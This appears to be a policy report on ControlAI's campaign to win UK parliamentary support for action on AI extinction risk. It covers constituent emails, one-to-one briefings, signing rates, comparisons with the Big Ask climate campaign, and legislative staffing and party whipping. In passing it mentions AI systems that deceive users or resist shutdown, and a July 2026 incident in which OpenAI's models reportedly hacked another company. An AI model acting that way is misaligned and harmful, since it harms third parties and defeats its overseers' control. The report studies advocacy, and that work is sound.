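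ControlAI could run a similar test by asking subscribers in a random half of constituencies to write a month before the rest, then comparing how many MPs in each half signed. But if all its emails so far have produced only 5 to 10 supporters, the difference might be too small to distinguish from chance. ControlAI would probably learn more by testing an easier request, such as asking MPs to forward a letter to a minister.

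### The Big Ask and the Climate Change Act

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is the strongest British example of mass letter-writing that preceded a new law. The group launched it in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead, to demand a law requiring annual cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, according to lgonza, and more than 100 organisations joined a supporting coalition. The letters asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a formal statement that MPs can sign but the Commons rarely debates. In total, 412 MPs signed, or 64% of the House. Ministers do not normally sign such motions, so the share among MPs free to sign was higher.

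The government announced a climate bill in November 2006, 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. It was the first national law anywhere to set binding long-term emissions targets.

Much else happened in those 18 months. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and used the environment to change his party's image. In September 2006 he joined Friends of the Earth in calling for a climate bill, so the Labour government risked looking less green than its opponents. In October the economist Nicholas Stern reported to the Treasury that unchecked climate change would cost far more than preventing it. Labour had already made climate change a priority abroad, but was on course to miss its own carbon dioxide target at home. MPs passed the bill by 463 to 3 in the final Commons vote, so there was little opposition left for letters to overcome.

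These events explain why both parties wanted to act on climate change, but not why they chose this kind of law. Friends of the Earth had drafted a bill with legal targets before either party leadership adopted the idea. Neil Carter and Mike Childs (2018) credit the group with putting the proposal on the agenda and using the rivalry between the parties to advance it. Childs worked for Friends of the Earth, so he was not neutral, but the order of events supports the argument. The letters probably helped focus the parties' competition on one particular bill, though the government chose five-year carbon budgets over the annual targets that campaigners wanted.

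Without that rivalry, a campaign can stall despite support in Parliament. Zero Hour, a small climate group that also relies on pressure from constituents, has gathered many supporters in Parliament since 2020 for its Climate and Nature Bill. In January 2025 MPs voted to adjourn the debate, which ended the bill's progress for that session.

| Campaign | Public participation | Support from politicians | Resulting law |
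|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask, 2005–2008 | About 200,000 letter writers | 412 MPs signed a motion | Climate Change Act 2008 |
| Zero Hour, since 2020 | 75,523 registered supporters | 192 MPs and 54 peers | None |
| ControlAI's UK emails, to May 2026 | More than 10,000 emails | An estimated 5 to 10 signatures | None |

The Big Ask got about 310 people per MP to write letters. ControlAI's subscribers have sent about 15 emails per MP, so the AI campaign would need roughly 20 times as many emails to match it.

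The political conditions also differ, and how much depends on what campaigners ask for. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Campaigners who want a ban therefore have to persuade the government to reverse a stated policy. Campaigning for binding rules on the most powerful models is closer to the climate case, because Labour promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto and a Labour MP can ask ministers to keep that promise without opposing the party.

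## Professional briefings of UK parliamentarians and cross-party groups

ControlAI won over most of its British supporters by briefing legislators one at a time and then asking them to sign a statement. Its staff began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* dates the first briefings to September 2024 and the systematic effort to November. ControlAI's summary of its results counts from December, so estimates of how fast the campaign grew depend on the start date.

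### From a cold email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians. At first she looked for people already interested in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected, according to her earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). When someone did not reply, she wrote again, often several times. She reports that nobody got angry and some thanked her.

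A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez opens with a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She hands over the list of signatories because a stranger who made the claim without it would have to prove it on the spot. She then explains that developers train AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so even the developers don't fully understand how the systems work. She brings press cuttings, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.

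At the end of a meeting, she asks the parliamentarian to sign, and tries to remember to ask which colleague might also be interested. She now brings up possible next steps earlier, because one parliamentarian interrupted her explanation to ask what they could do about the problem. Parliamentarians are nearly always polite, so she judges a meeting by whether they sign, introduce a colleague or offer to host an event.

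By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs accounted for 42%, peers for 35% and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%. That is about 59 MPs, or 9% of the House of Commons, in a year and a half.

In May 2025 about one in three of the people she had briefed had signed. A year later the figure was about 48.5%, according to lgonza and a co-author, who exclude people who had backed the campaign before their meeting. ControlAI may have become more persuasive, or some people may have taken months to decide. The rate also covers only legislators who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails.

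### Who signed

The statement first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, then turns to security and regulation. MPs and staff who saw an early version told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The group kept the word, and people still signed. The wording probably helped, since a signatory only has to agree that experts have given this warning.

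By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then. Even if every one was a first meeting, a signing rate of 48.5% would give only about 80 signatures, so roughly 45 people must have signed by routes other than a briefing. Constituents' emails led to 5 to 10 of those signatures, and colleagues may have prompted many of the rest. García Martínez writes that once there were 40 or 50 supporters, they began making introductions and meetings became easier to get.

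ControlAI's public list fits her account. That month it named 120 supporters, including 44 MPs. All four Plaid Cymru MPs had signed, as had all four Greens elected in 2024 and five of the nine Scottish National Party MPs. In a group of four, one convinced member can easily talk to the other three. The campaign is cross-party, but the larger parties were much harder to win over. 25 Labour MPs had signed, about 6% of the parliamentary party, along with three Conservatives and one of the 72 Liberal Democrats elected in 2024.

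Recruitment has slowed. The campaign grew from roughly two dozen supporters in May 2025 to over 100 that December, or about 11 a month, and then added about five a month until May 2026. The total was still "more than 125" at the end of July, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), and ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, gave the same figure in August. The easiest people to persuade may already have signed. ControlAI had also planned to spend 2026 turning support into policy, so its staff may have had less time to recruit.

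### How the campaign compares with others

In May 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety. They recorded how many politicians each campaign had recruited, how long it took and how many staff worked on Parliament. They also rated how much each campaign asked of a politician, how new its issue was, and whether it began with advantages such as well-connected founders or celebrity backers. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and was the only campaign to start without such advantages.

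ControlAI is best compared with two other small campaigns that asked individual politicians to take a public position. Zero Hour, the climate group, took about five and a half years to recruit its 192 MPs and 54 peers. The People's Pledge, launched in 2011 to demand a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 MPs in about 12 months. A wealthy Labour donor chaired it, Boris Johnson signed within ten days, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum.

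The assessment puts ControlAI at about 94 recruits a year, more than either of the other two, but only ControlAI's total includes members of the devolved legislatures.

| Campaign | Period | All recruits per year | MPs and peers per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16 months | 94 | 70 | 33 to 35 |
| Zero Hour | About 5.5 years | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | About 12 months | 87 | 87 | 87 |

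Among MPs alone, ControlAI has recruited no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. Its overall rate would also be 75 a year rather than 94 if counted from September 2024, when García Martínez gave her first briefings.

The assessment's conclusion that direct briefings are more efficient than grassroots campaigns such as Zero Hour is also weaker than it looks. It credits ControlAI with 31 recruits a year for each of its roughly three parliamentary staff, but it gives Zero Hour only one or two such staff, which works out at 22 to 45 recruits each. These staff counts also leave out other work that went into winning signatures. ControlAI employed between 9 and 15 people in total, and some of the others worked on the videos, press coverage and email tools that may have made MPs readier to sign. Zero Hour had unpaid supporters doing similar work.

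The authors have ties to ControlAI and already knew its results when they chose the eight campaigns to compare it with. Five of the eight are about climate or the environment. Two did not mainly recruit national legislators. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. But the authors deliberately chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which makes the comparison harder for ControlAI, and they published their figures so that others could check them.

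Extinction from AI was, as the paper says, a much less familiar subject in Parliament than climate change or Europe, but AI regulation already had some political and public support. Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023, Labour had promised binding rules, and 79% of the public wanted an AI regulator in ControlAI's own poll. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that a small team can quickly persuade several dozen MPs and peers to sign a strongly worded statement about AI, but not the paper's claim that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk. The paper did not compare what the campaigns cost, and ControlAI had not changed any law.

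### Whether signatures show commitment

*The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an early 2026 essay by the originator of ControlAI's strategy, drew the sharpest public argument about the campaign. The essay argues that AI policy organisations have avoided the subject of extinction for years because they assumed politicians would dismiss it. ControlAI instead raised it with politicians, and 112 signed.

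One unimpressed commenter counted only 35 MPs among the 112 signatories and searched for what five of them, chosen at random, had said about AI. He found a speech about superintelligence by Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru. For the other four he found either nothing or remarks on other matters, such as deepfakes and the climate effects of data centres. He also pointed out that 33 MPs had recently signed a motion about the harm chatbots could do to users' mental health, so 35 signatures might reflect little more than a general dislike of AI. Another commenter thought a politician's attention is enough to win support for a vague statement, but not for a law that costs companies a lot of money, which requires real conviction.

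The essay's author replied that he was answering a narrower claim, made to ControlAI by experts, that politicians could not hear about extinction. He said they plainly could. The head of CeSIA, a French organisation that also works to raise awareness of AI risk, said getting two debates in the House of Lords was impressive.

The signatures disprove the prediction that no politician would take up the subject, but they don't show how much a signatory would give up for it, or even that the signatories want the same thing. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities as well as recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. Someone who wants to stop the race to superintelligence might not welcome that investment.

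The signatories' later actions are better evidence. Two peers thanked ControlAI for its help during debates in January 2026. Lord Fairfax did so in a speech about superintelligence to a Grand Committee, which meets outside the Lords chamber (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026), and Lord Hunt did so in a chamber debate on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Alex Sobel tabled an amendment and then a bill that the group had helped to write. In November 2026 Lake led what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI systems. However, these are only four people, and Lake was the commenter's one exception.

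The letter of September 2026 is the best sign of wider commitment. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers backed a ban, which the original statement does not mention. Stan reported that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. If most of them had already signed the statement, a majority of ControlAI's Westminster supporters were willing to go further when asked. The hacking incident at OpenAI in July probably made that easier.

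A signature can also be useful later because voters can see it. According to mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou*, the website TheyWorkForYou now lists the motions and open letters each MP has signed, because MPs in the same party have very similar voting records. A constituent who knows their MP has signed can ask for something more demanding without explaining the subject from scratch.

### Industry's meetings with ministers

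AI companies direct much of their effort at ministers, who can change policy without waiting for a backbencher. lgonza and the co-author searched the government's published records and the register of consultant lobbyists for October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), about five a week. More than 50 organisations had this access. ControlAI had about one meeting with the executive, at the prime minister's office, and none at DSIT.

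The industry's 530 meetings were with ministers, while ControlAI's 160 were with legislators, including some in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast, so the two figures are not directly comparable. MPs do not have to publish their meetings, so nobody knows how many the industry briefed, though García Martínez says several MPs and their staff told her that technology firms often lobby them. The 530 meetings also involved dozens of organisations, which may have discussed data centres or public contracts rather than extinction. Both counts omit informal conversations.

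The comparison within DSIT, the department in charge of AI policy, is fairer because it compares industry and non-industry meetings at the same department. The paper gives a ratio of 8.7 to 1 across 350 meetings, which implies about 36 meetings with people from outside the industry. Elsewhere it gives that number as 28, which would make the ratio about 11 to 1. Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings, about as many as everyone outside the industry combined on the first count and more on the second.

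ControlAI's support is concentrated among people who cannot make the decision, while the industry regularly meets those who can. These meetings do not prove that ministers did what the companies wanted, and a technology department needs to meet technology companies to do its job. An MP who has signed the statement can reduce the gap in access a little by asking a minister to meet campaigners, which may help more than another signature.

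### All-party parliamentary groups

Campaigners can also work through an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), an informal group of MPs and peers interested in one subject. APPGs have no formal powers, so they cannot amend a bill or compel witnesses to attend. Ministers do not have to answer their reports, whereas by convention the government replies to reports from Parliament's official select committees.

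To appear on Parliament's register, a cross-party group needs at least 20 members and four officers, who are responsible for following the rules. An MP can be an officer of no more than six groups. Parliament introduced these limits in 2023 and 2024, after the number of groups passed 700 and MPs grew worried that lobbyists were using the groups to buy access. Groups must declare outside support worth more than £1,500 a year from any one source, and foreign governments can no longer provide or pay for their staff.

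Parliament does not fund all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs), so a charity, trade association or consultancy often acts as the secretariat, booking speakers, drafting reports and keeping in touch with members. This work gives an outside organisation a reason to talk to the same parliamentarians every few weeks. Results UK, a charity that campaigns on international development, runs secretariats for several groups and, after 40 years of work, counts more than 375 parliamentarians among their members. Joining an APPG commits a politician to even less than signing a statement does, but it gives the charity a continuing relationship with that politician.

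The APPG on Artificial Intelligence has existed since 2017. The Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank, has run its secretariat with money from firms including Deloitte and Microsoft. The group takes evidence from companies, academics and officials and publishes it. Most of its work has concerned how Britain should use and govern AI across the economy, and frontier risk has been a minor theme. One of its founders, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, has signed ControlAI's statement, but the debates, the amendment and the bill on superintelligence came from individual members.

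Students and researchers at Cambridge helped to set up an earlier group, the APPG for Future Generations, in the late 2010s. Its small staff briefed members on pandemics, AI and other extreme risks. The staff claimed some credit when the House of Lords appointed a committee on risk planning in 2020. But the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded Cambridge's centre for the study of existential risk and sat on the committee, could have argued for it without any APPG, and Covid-19 had also shown why it was needed.

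The nearest American equivalent of an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is a congressional caucus. Caucuses in the House of Representatives also register and have no formal powers, but they can't have their own staff or accept outside money, so members' offices do the work. A campaign group therefore can't run a caucus the way Results UK runs an APPG. But caucus members can do more with what they learn. Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer both served as vice-chairs of the House's AI caucus and later led serious bills on frontier AI. Some caucuses also bargain as a bloc. Greg Casar, co-sponsor of the ban on superintelligence, became chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus in 2025, and its members can threaten to withhold nearly a hundred votes. An APPG can't make this kind of threat because its members vote with their parties.

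### What a constituent adds to a briefing

ControlAI's staff know more than most volunteers, and their briefings last 45 minutes, compared with 15 at most for a surgery appointment. They can also brief peers, who have no constituents and so no particular reason to see a volunteer. But MPs have no obligation to respond to professionals who live outside their constituency, so staff can only keep writing and hope for a reply.

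A constituent is therefore most useful where the professionals have failed to get a meeting. About nine in ten MPs had not had a first briefing from García Martínez by February 2026. If a constituent persuades one of them to accept a briefing, the professionals can explain the issue. The chance of a signature would probably be lower than 48.5%, because an MP who needed prompting is likely to be less interested than one who answered a cold email. It would still be much higher than the chance from a single template email.

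Constituents can also credibly tell an MP that people in the area care, which ControlAI cannot do for them. García Martínez brings national polls to her meetings to show public concern, but these are weak evidence of opinion in a single constituency. She credits constituents' emails with making the issue more prominent as the campaign spread, and ControlAI says on its home page that lawmakers signed partly because of them. ControlAI has an interest in saying so, since it wants more people to write. According to its page on its UK work, it has also set up local groups, called Citizens Chapters, for supporters who want to do more.

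PauseAI UK combines the two approaches on about £100,000 a year. It sent a memo to every MP before the Westminster Hall debate of December 2025, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, and its local groups ask volunteers to meet their own MPs. These volunteers can follow up after staff have moved on to other MPs, for example by asking an MP who signed in the spring whether they have written to the minister.

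Hutchinson calls some political acts "non-delegatable" because any one person can do only so much of them. Donors can pay ControlAI to hire another adviser, who might brief a hundred more parliamentarians, but that adviser would still be a constituent of only one MP.

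## How much staff legislators have to absorb AI briefings

After a briefing, someone in the legislator's office has to check the claims, write them up and draft whatever the legislator has agreed to do. A member of the US House has about four staff for this kind of policy work. A British MP has one or two, and most peers do the work themselves.

### What each office can afford

The average House member has $1,928,100 a year to run an office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Members' Representational Allowance* (2026). In 2025 members spent about 71% of this on pay, or roughly $1.37 million each. They may hire no more than 18 permanent staff, a limit that *Congressional Salaries and Allowances* (Brudnick, 2025) traces to 1975. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) counted about 15 people per office in the House telephone directory, eight in Washington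 and seven in the district. The Washington group usually includes a chief of staff, a press secretary, a scheduler and a receptionist, which leaves about four people to work on legislation.

Senators have more than twice as much money, with allowances averaging $4,664,423 for the 2026 financial year (Congressional Research Service, *Senators' Official Personnel and Office Expense Account (SOPOEA)*, 2026). The formula includes $677,100 for legislative assistance, enough for three well-paid aides, though senators may spend it on other things. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) puts the number of staff in senators' offices at 4,162, or about 42 per senator.

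The Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA) funds British MPs' offices. IPSA's *Consultation on the framework for setting MPs' budgets* (2026) gives the staffing budget for 2026–27 as £276,540, with more for MPs in the London area. At $1.33 to the pound, that is about $370,000, roughly a quarter of a US House member's payroll. The British budget also has to cover pension contributions, which the US House pays from another account. The budget assumes five full-time staff, according to a parliamentary answer by the MP Charlotte Nichols (Nichols (2026), in *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*). Most MPs underspend, so some could probably hire another researcher.

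In a second answer, *Members*, Nichols (2026) listed about 3,900 staff by type for 2024–25. Only 1,023 were researchers, while 2,055 held "executive" posts and the rest were administrators. Executive posts include caseworkers, communications officers and constituency support staff, according to IPSA's *Provisional staffing budgets for 2026-2027*.

MEPs' staff budgets fall between those of MPs and House members. The EU's 2026 budget provides €273.7 million for MEPs' assistants (Council of the EU, 2025), or about €380,000 per MEP. Peers can claim an allowance for each day they attend the House of Lords, but have no budget for staff.

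| Office | Staff budget | Usual staff | Policy staff | Casework and local staff | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House member | About $1.37 million spent on pay (2025) | 15 (2023) | About 4 (estimate) | Most of 7 in the district | Congressional Research Service; Petersen |
| US senator | $4.66 million for the whole office, mostly pay (2026) | 42 (2022) | Some of 25 in Washington | Most of 17 in the state | Congressional Research Service; Petersen and Wolanin |
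| UK MP | £276,540, or £296,080 in London (2026–27) | 5 full-time equivalents | 1.6 researchers (2024–25) | 3.2, including communications staff (2024–25) | IPSA; Nichols |
| UK peer | None | Usually none | The peer | None, as peers have no constituents | – |
| MEP | About €380,000 (2026) | Often 2 or 3 in Brussels, plus local staff | Mainly the Brussels assistants | Mainly the local assistants | Council of the EU |

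British MPs have more staff per resident than US House members do. An MP with five staff has one staffer for every 21,000 residents, while a House member has one for about every 50,000. The higher ratio helps with casework, which grows with the number of residents, but it helps much less with AI policy, because a bill on frontier models takes as long to understand in a small constituency as in a large one.

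### From a meeting to a memo in Washington

In Washington, a voter who asks to discuss AI will often meet a legislative assistant who handles technology and several other subjects. The assistant takes notes and, if the request seems worth pursuing, sends a short memo to the legislative director, who oversees the office's policy work. The member may see only a recommendation to cosponsor a bill or question a witness. If the member wants an amendment, the assistant can ask the nonpartisan lawyers in the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel to write it. A member of the Energy and Commerce Committee can also consult the committee's staff, who numbered 88 in 2023.

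Vague requests usually go no further than the assistant, who has nothing to recommend. Even a precise request can fail because the legislative director has more urgent business. Senators' aides can specialise more, but a large office may also put more people between the visitor and the senator.

Visitors to a district office may meet only a caseworker or field representative, two of the most common jobs there according to the House Office of Inspector General (2021). These staff deal with problems such as late benefit payments. In an informal 2024 POPVOX survey described by Roll Call (2026), House offices reported averages of 10 to 51 new cases a week. Volunteers who meet local staff should ask which assistant in Washington covers AI and send that person the same request.

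AI briefings will compete with a lot of other constituent contact for staff time. In testimony to Congress, the political scientist Michael Neblo (2025) estimated that about one adult in seven contacts a member each year, and said that even this regularly overwhelms staff. If all of them wrote to their House member rather than a senator, the average House office would hear from about 85,000 people a year.

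### Meeting the legislator in Westminster

In Britain the politician more often hears the case in person, and an MP who attends can agree to something on the spot. Politicians attended 126 of ControlAI's 140 first briefings, but that figure comes from one persistent organisation, and a volunteer may do worse.

A written question to a minister is the easiest request to agree to, since a researcher can draft one the same afternoon. By late 2025 MPs were submitting more than 600 per sitting day, over twice the long-term average, according to the Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026). Small offices can clearly manage them, though one more question attracts little notice. An amendment takes more work. Parliamentary clerks will help put it into proper form, but somebody else has to decide what the law should say. ControlAI did much of that work for Alex Sobel.

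If no researcher attended the meeting, the MP has to remember what was said and find time to pass it on. Offices often receive hundreds of messages a day, and staff struggle to get the MP to approve outgoing work (PoliticsHome). In a survey of 627 MPs' staff, 64% had difficulty meeting the demands of the job on time, though unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond (PoliticsHome). An office of five is also less able than an American one to keep policy work separate from casework, so a surge in housing cases can take up the researcher's week too.

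Staff who learn about AI may soon leave. Only 36% of those employed in February 2020 were still in post four years later. In March 2026 the median length of service was 528 days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority and Members* (2026). That figure partly reflects the 2024 election, which brought in hundreds of new MPs 20 months earlier. Still, a volunteer who returns after two years may well have to start again with a new researcher. It helps to leave a one-page note with a draft question and send copies to the MP and the researcher.

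Peers have no caseload, so they can give a subject more of their own attention. The peer who hears the briefing also speaks in the debate, so nothing is lost in relaying it through staff. But a peer without staff has nobody to chase a late reply from a minister or check a campaign's draft for errors.

### Assistants and group advisers in Brussels

The European Parliament's *Decision of the Bureau of 19 May and 9 July 2008* (2009) allows MEPs to employ accredited assistants, who work mainly in Brussels, and local assistants in their home country. Accredited assistants follow committee business and draft amendments, but a voter at home is likely to meet a local assistant.

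Each political group also employs advisers who follow particular committees and recommend how its MEPs should vote. An MEP's assistant may draft a good amendment that fails because the group's adviser prefers another text. If Parliament has no AI law before it, the assistant can only draft a question for the MEP to ask the Commission. MEPs on the responsible committee can do more with a briefing, especially a rapporteur, who also has help from the committee's officials.

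These arrangements favour different kinds of briefing. An American legislative assistant can read a ten-page analysis, ask hard questions and keep the file, but cannot commit the member to anything. An MP can commit at once, though perhaps without anyone having checked the analysis. ControlAI's counts of briefings in the United States and Britain therefore measure different things.

### Research services that all members share

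Small offices can get expert help from outside. In Washington, the Congressional Research Service answers confidential questions from members and their staff and publishes reports that do not recommend a policy. Its 2025 report *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* compared American and foreign approaches. A sceptical staffer can ask the service to check a campaigner's claims at no cost to the office.

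The Office of Technology Assessment studied new technologies for Congress from the early 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, has since taken over some of this work. In 2025 it assessed the human effects of generative AI and found it hard to reach firm conclusions about the risks, partly because developers withhold key technical information. More staff in Congress would not solve that problem unless the law also made companies disclose more.

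The R Street Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress* says the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service have 39% fewer staff than they once did. Yet senior congressional staff's satisfaction with their access to good nonpartisan expertise more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, according to a survey reported in The Fulcrum. The survey covered all subjects, so staff may still lack good advice on AI.

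Technology fellowships bring specialists into congressional offices, usually for a year. TechCongress has placed technologists since 2016, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with expertise in AI and biosecurity. Outside donors pay the fellows, so an office gets an expert for free, but the donors may have views of their own. Politico reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. It also reported that Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

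In Britain, the House of Commons Library answers individual questions from MPs and their staff and prepares briefings for many debates. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short, externally reviewed notes for both Houses, including a January 2024 note on the policy implications of AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service does similar work for MEPs and published a note on general-purpose AI in 2023. Both notes predate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company, so a legislator who wants to know what it means has to ask for a newer briefing.

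Academics also brief legislators. In July 2026 Oxford researchers told MPs that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but controls only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026). The next day a Commons committee published similar worries about dependence on foreign technology, though it must have written most of its report before the briefing. The researchers wanted Britain and other middle powers to develop advanced AI together. An MP who also met ControlAI that month would have heard two well-informed groups recommend very different policies.

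### What legislators know about AI

Most evidence that legislators know little about AI is anecdotal. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who said that at least five congressional offices they met in December 2024 were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later the advocate met a representative who did not know that people cannot simply read how a large language model works. In April 2025 a district office director asked for material explaining what a data centre is. García Martínez writes that British parliamentarians were also surprised to learn that nobody programs AI systems to deceive users or resist being shut down.

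These stories are plausible, but both writers were arguing for more advocacy and had reason to remember the worst meetings. Mass_Driver does not say how many offices already knew the answers. A district director mostly manages local staff, so that request is weak evidence of what the member knew. All the American meetings took place before the hack and the many AI bills of 2026.

Some members of Congress know a great deal about AI. Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in the subject, and Don Beyer began studying machine learning at George Mason University while in office. A short factual quiz given to a random sample of legislators and their staff would show how common such knowledge is.

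### Whom thin staffing helps

Advocates often argue that outside briefings are more valuable when offices are overstretched. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff (2006) offered a possible explanation when they described lobbying as a subsidy, in which lobbyists give information and labour to legislators who already share their goals but lack the staff to pursue them. ControlAI's help with Sobel's bill and Anthropic's offer of a finished draft to members of Congress both fit this description well.

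Companies can offer much more of this help for free. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, by Mass_Driver's count, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Many of them probably worked on taxes or competition law rather than AI, but a company with dozens of lobbyists can easily move several to AI when a bill appears, while a volunteer group may have nobody in Washington that week.

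Evidence from American states suggests that thin staffing can help business. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings conservative state legislators together with companies. Legislators were more likely to use these bills where they had less time and fewer staff of their own. State legislators are often part-time, so the effect may be weaker in Congress. It could be stronger in the Lords, where a peer may have no help.

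Campaigners have one advantage in offices that have heard only from industry, because an office that has already met ten company lobbyists will probably learn more from its first meeting with a critic than from an eleventh lobbyist. A small staff therefore makes a campaigner's briefing more valuable mainly in these offices, and only if the campaigner can get a meeting. More policy staff would make each briefing matter less, but would also help an office notice when either side was wrong, so campaigners who trust their evidence should want legislators to have more staff.

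## Party discipline and how often one legislator's vote matters

A briefing may persuade an MP who then votes the other way because the party requires it. The Commons held 515 votes in the parliamentary session from July 2024 to April 2026. *Rebel Rebel*, by the political scientist Philip Cowley, found that Labour MPs defied their party's instructions in only 45 of them, often with just one or two MPs rebelling. The government won every vote on which it had given instructions, so no rebel's vote changed a result.

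### How the whips get their votes

Each party appoints some of its MPs as whips, who tell colleagues how to vote and tell the leaders what colleagues will put up with. Anne Milton, a former Conservative deputy chief whip, called the job a "cross between a management lackey and a union shop steward", according to the Institute for Government's *Whips*.

Whips send MPs a written instruction, also called the whip, and underline each vote once, twice or three times to show how much it matters. A one-line whip asks MPs to attend. Under a two-line whip they need permission to stay away, and under a three-line whip they rarely get it.

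Whips can reward loyalty because they advise on who should become a minister and help allocate committee places and offices. Ministers must vote with the government or resign. In June 2025 Vicky Foxcroft resigned as a government whip because she could not support cuts to disability benefits. The law allows up to 95 ministers in the Commons, and their unpaid aides, who are also MPs, must be loyal too. Together, ministers and aides probably make up about a third of Labour's MPs. It therefore makes more sense for a volunteer whose MP is a minister to ask them to argue the case inside the government than to ask them to rebel.

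An MP who defies a three-line whip can lose the whip, which means being expelled from the parliamentary party but keeping the seat as an independent. Keir Starmer withdrew the whip from seven Labour MPs in July 2024, after only the third vote of the new parliament, for trying to scrap a limit on child benefits. Tony Blair's government had not done this to anyone over a vote in ten years. Cowley thinks the suspensions worked for a while, because no more than ten Labour MPs rebelled together until April 2025.

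Losing the whip is a serious punishment because the party also chooses its candidates. Bush (2019) explained in *Who are the 'chief whips', and how does 'whipping' affect UK politics?* that MPs receive the party's endorsement and its help at elections, and are expected to follow the whip in return. In September 2019, Boris Johnson removed the whip from 21 Conservatives, including Milton, who stood in her own constituency as an independent that December and lost. British MPs lack the primary voters who protect American representatives from their leaders. Canadian and Australian parties are at least as strict as British ones.

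Parties sometimes allow a free vote on a question of conscience, such as assisted dying, on which Labour MPs split almost evenly. Party discipline is strongest on confidence votes, and few government MPs would risk a general election over the rules for AI companies.

### Who decides what the Commons votes on

Ministers also control most of the timetable. Standing Order No. 14, a permanent rule of the Commons, gives government business precedence at every sitting, with a few exceptions set out in UK Parliament's *Arrangement of public business*. In each session, opposition parties choose the subject of debate on 20 days and a committee of backbenchers chooses it on 35, some of them in Westminster Hall. Another 13 Fridays go to private members' bills. Only these Fridays offer a regular route to a new law, because the other debates usually end without a vote or with a resolution that ministers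 can ignore. The numbers are set per session, not per year, and the last session ran for 21 months, though MPs can agree to add days.

Ministers can limit the time for their own bills too. On 17 June 2026 the Commons approved a timetable for a national security bill by 233 votes to 94, and Labour MPs cast all but two of the winning votes, according to UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026).

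A majority of MPs can take control of the Commons timetable from ministers, but they have to defy the whip to do it. In 2019, Boris Johnson expelled 21 Conservative MPs for joining the opposition in a vote to set aside the government's precedence for a day, which passed by 328 to 301. The Commons used that day to pass a bill against leaving the European Union without a deal. MPs have not done anything like this over AI. Ministers have not introduced the AI law that Labour promised in 2024, so MPs have had no government bill on frontier AI to amend or defeat.

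### Party unity in London, Washington and Brussels

The Rice index, which dates from 1925, measures how united a party is. It is the difference between the percentage of voting members who vote aye and the percentage who vote no, so a party that splits 90 to 10 scores 80. Labour averaged 97.3 over the 515 votes, which means that on average almost 99% of its voting MPs were on the same side. Its average score would be higher without the free votes.

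MEPs can formally abstain, which MPs cannot. Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland therefore used an index with three options in *Democratic Politics in the European Parliament* (2007). If a political group casts Y votes in favour, N against and A abstentions, and L is the largest of these numbers, then:

*Agreement = (L − ½(Y + N + A − L)) / (Y + N + A)*

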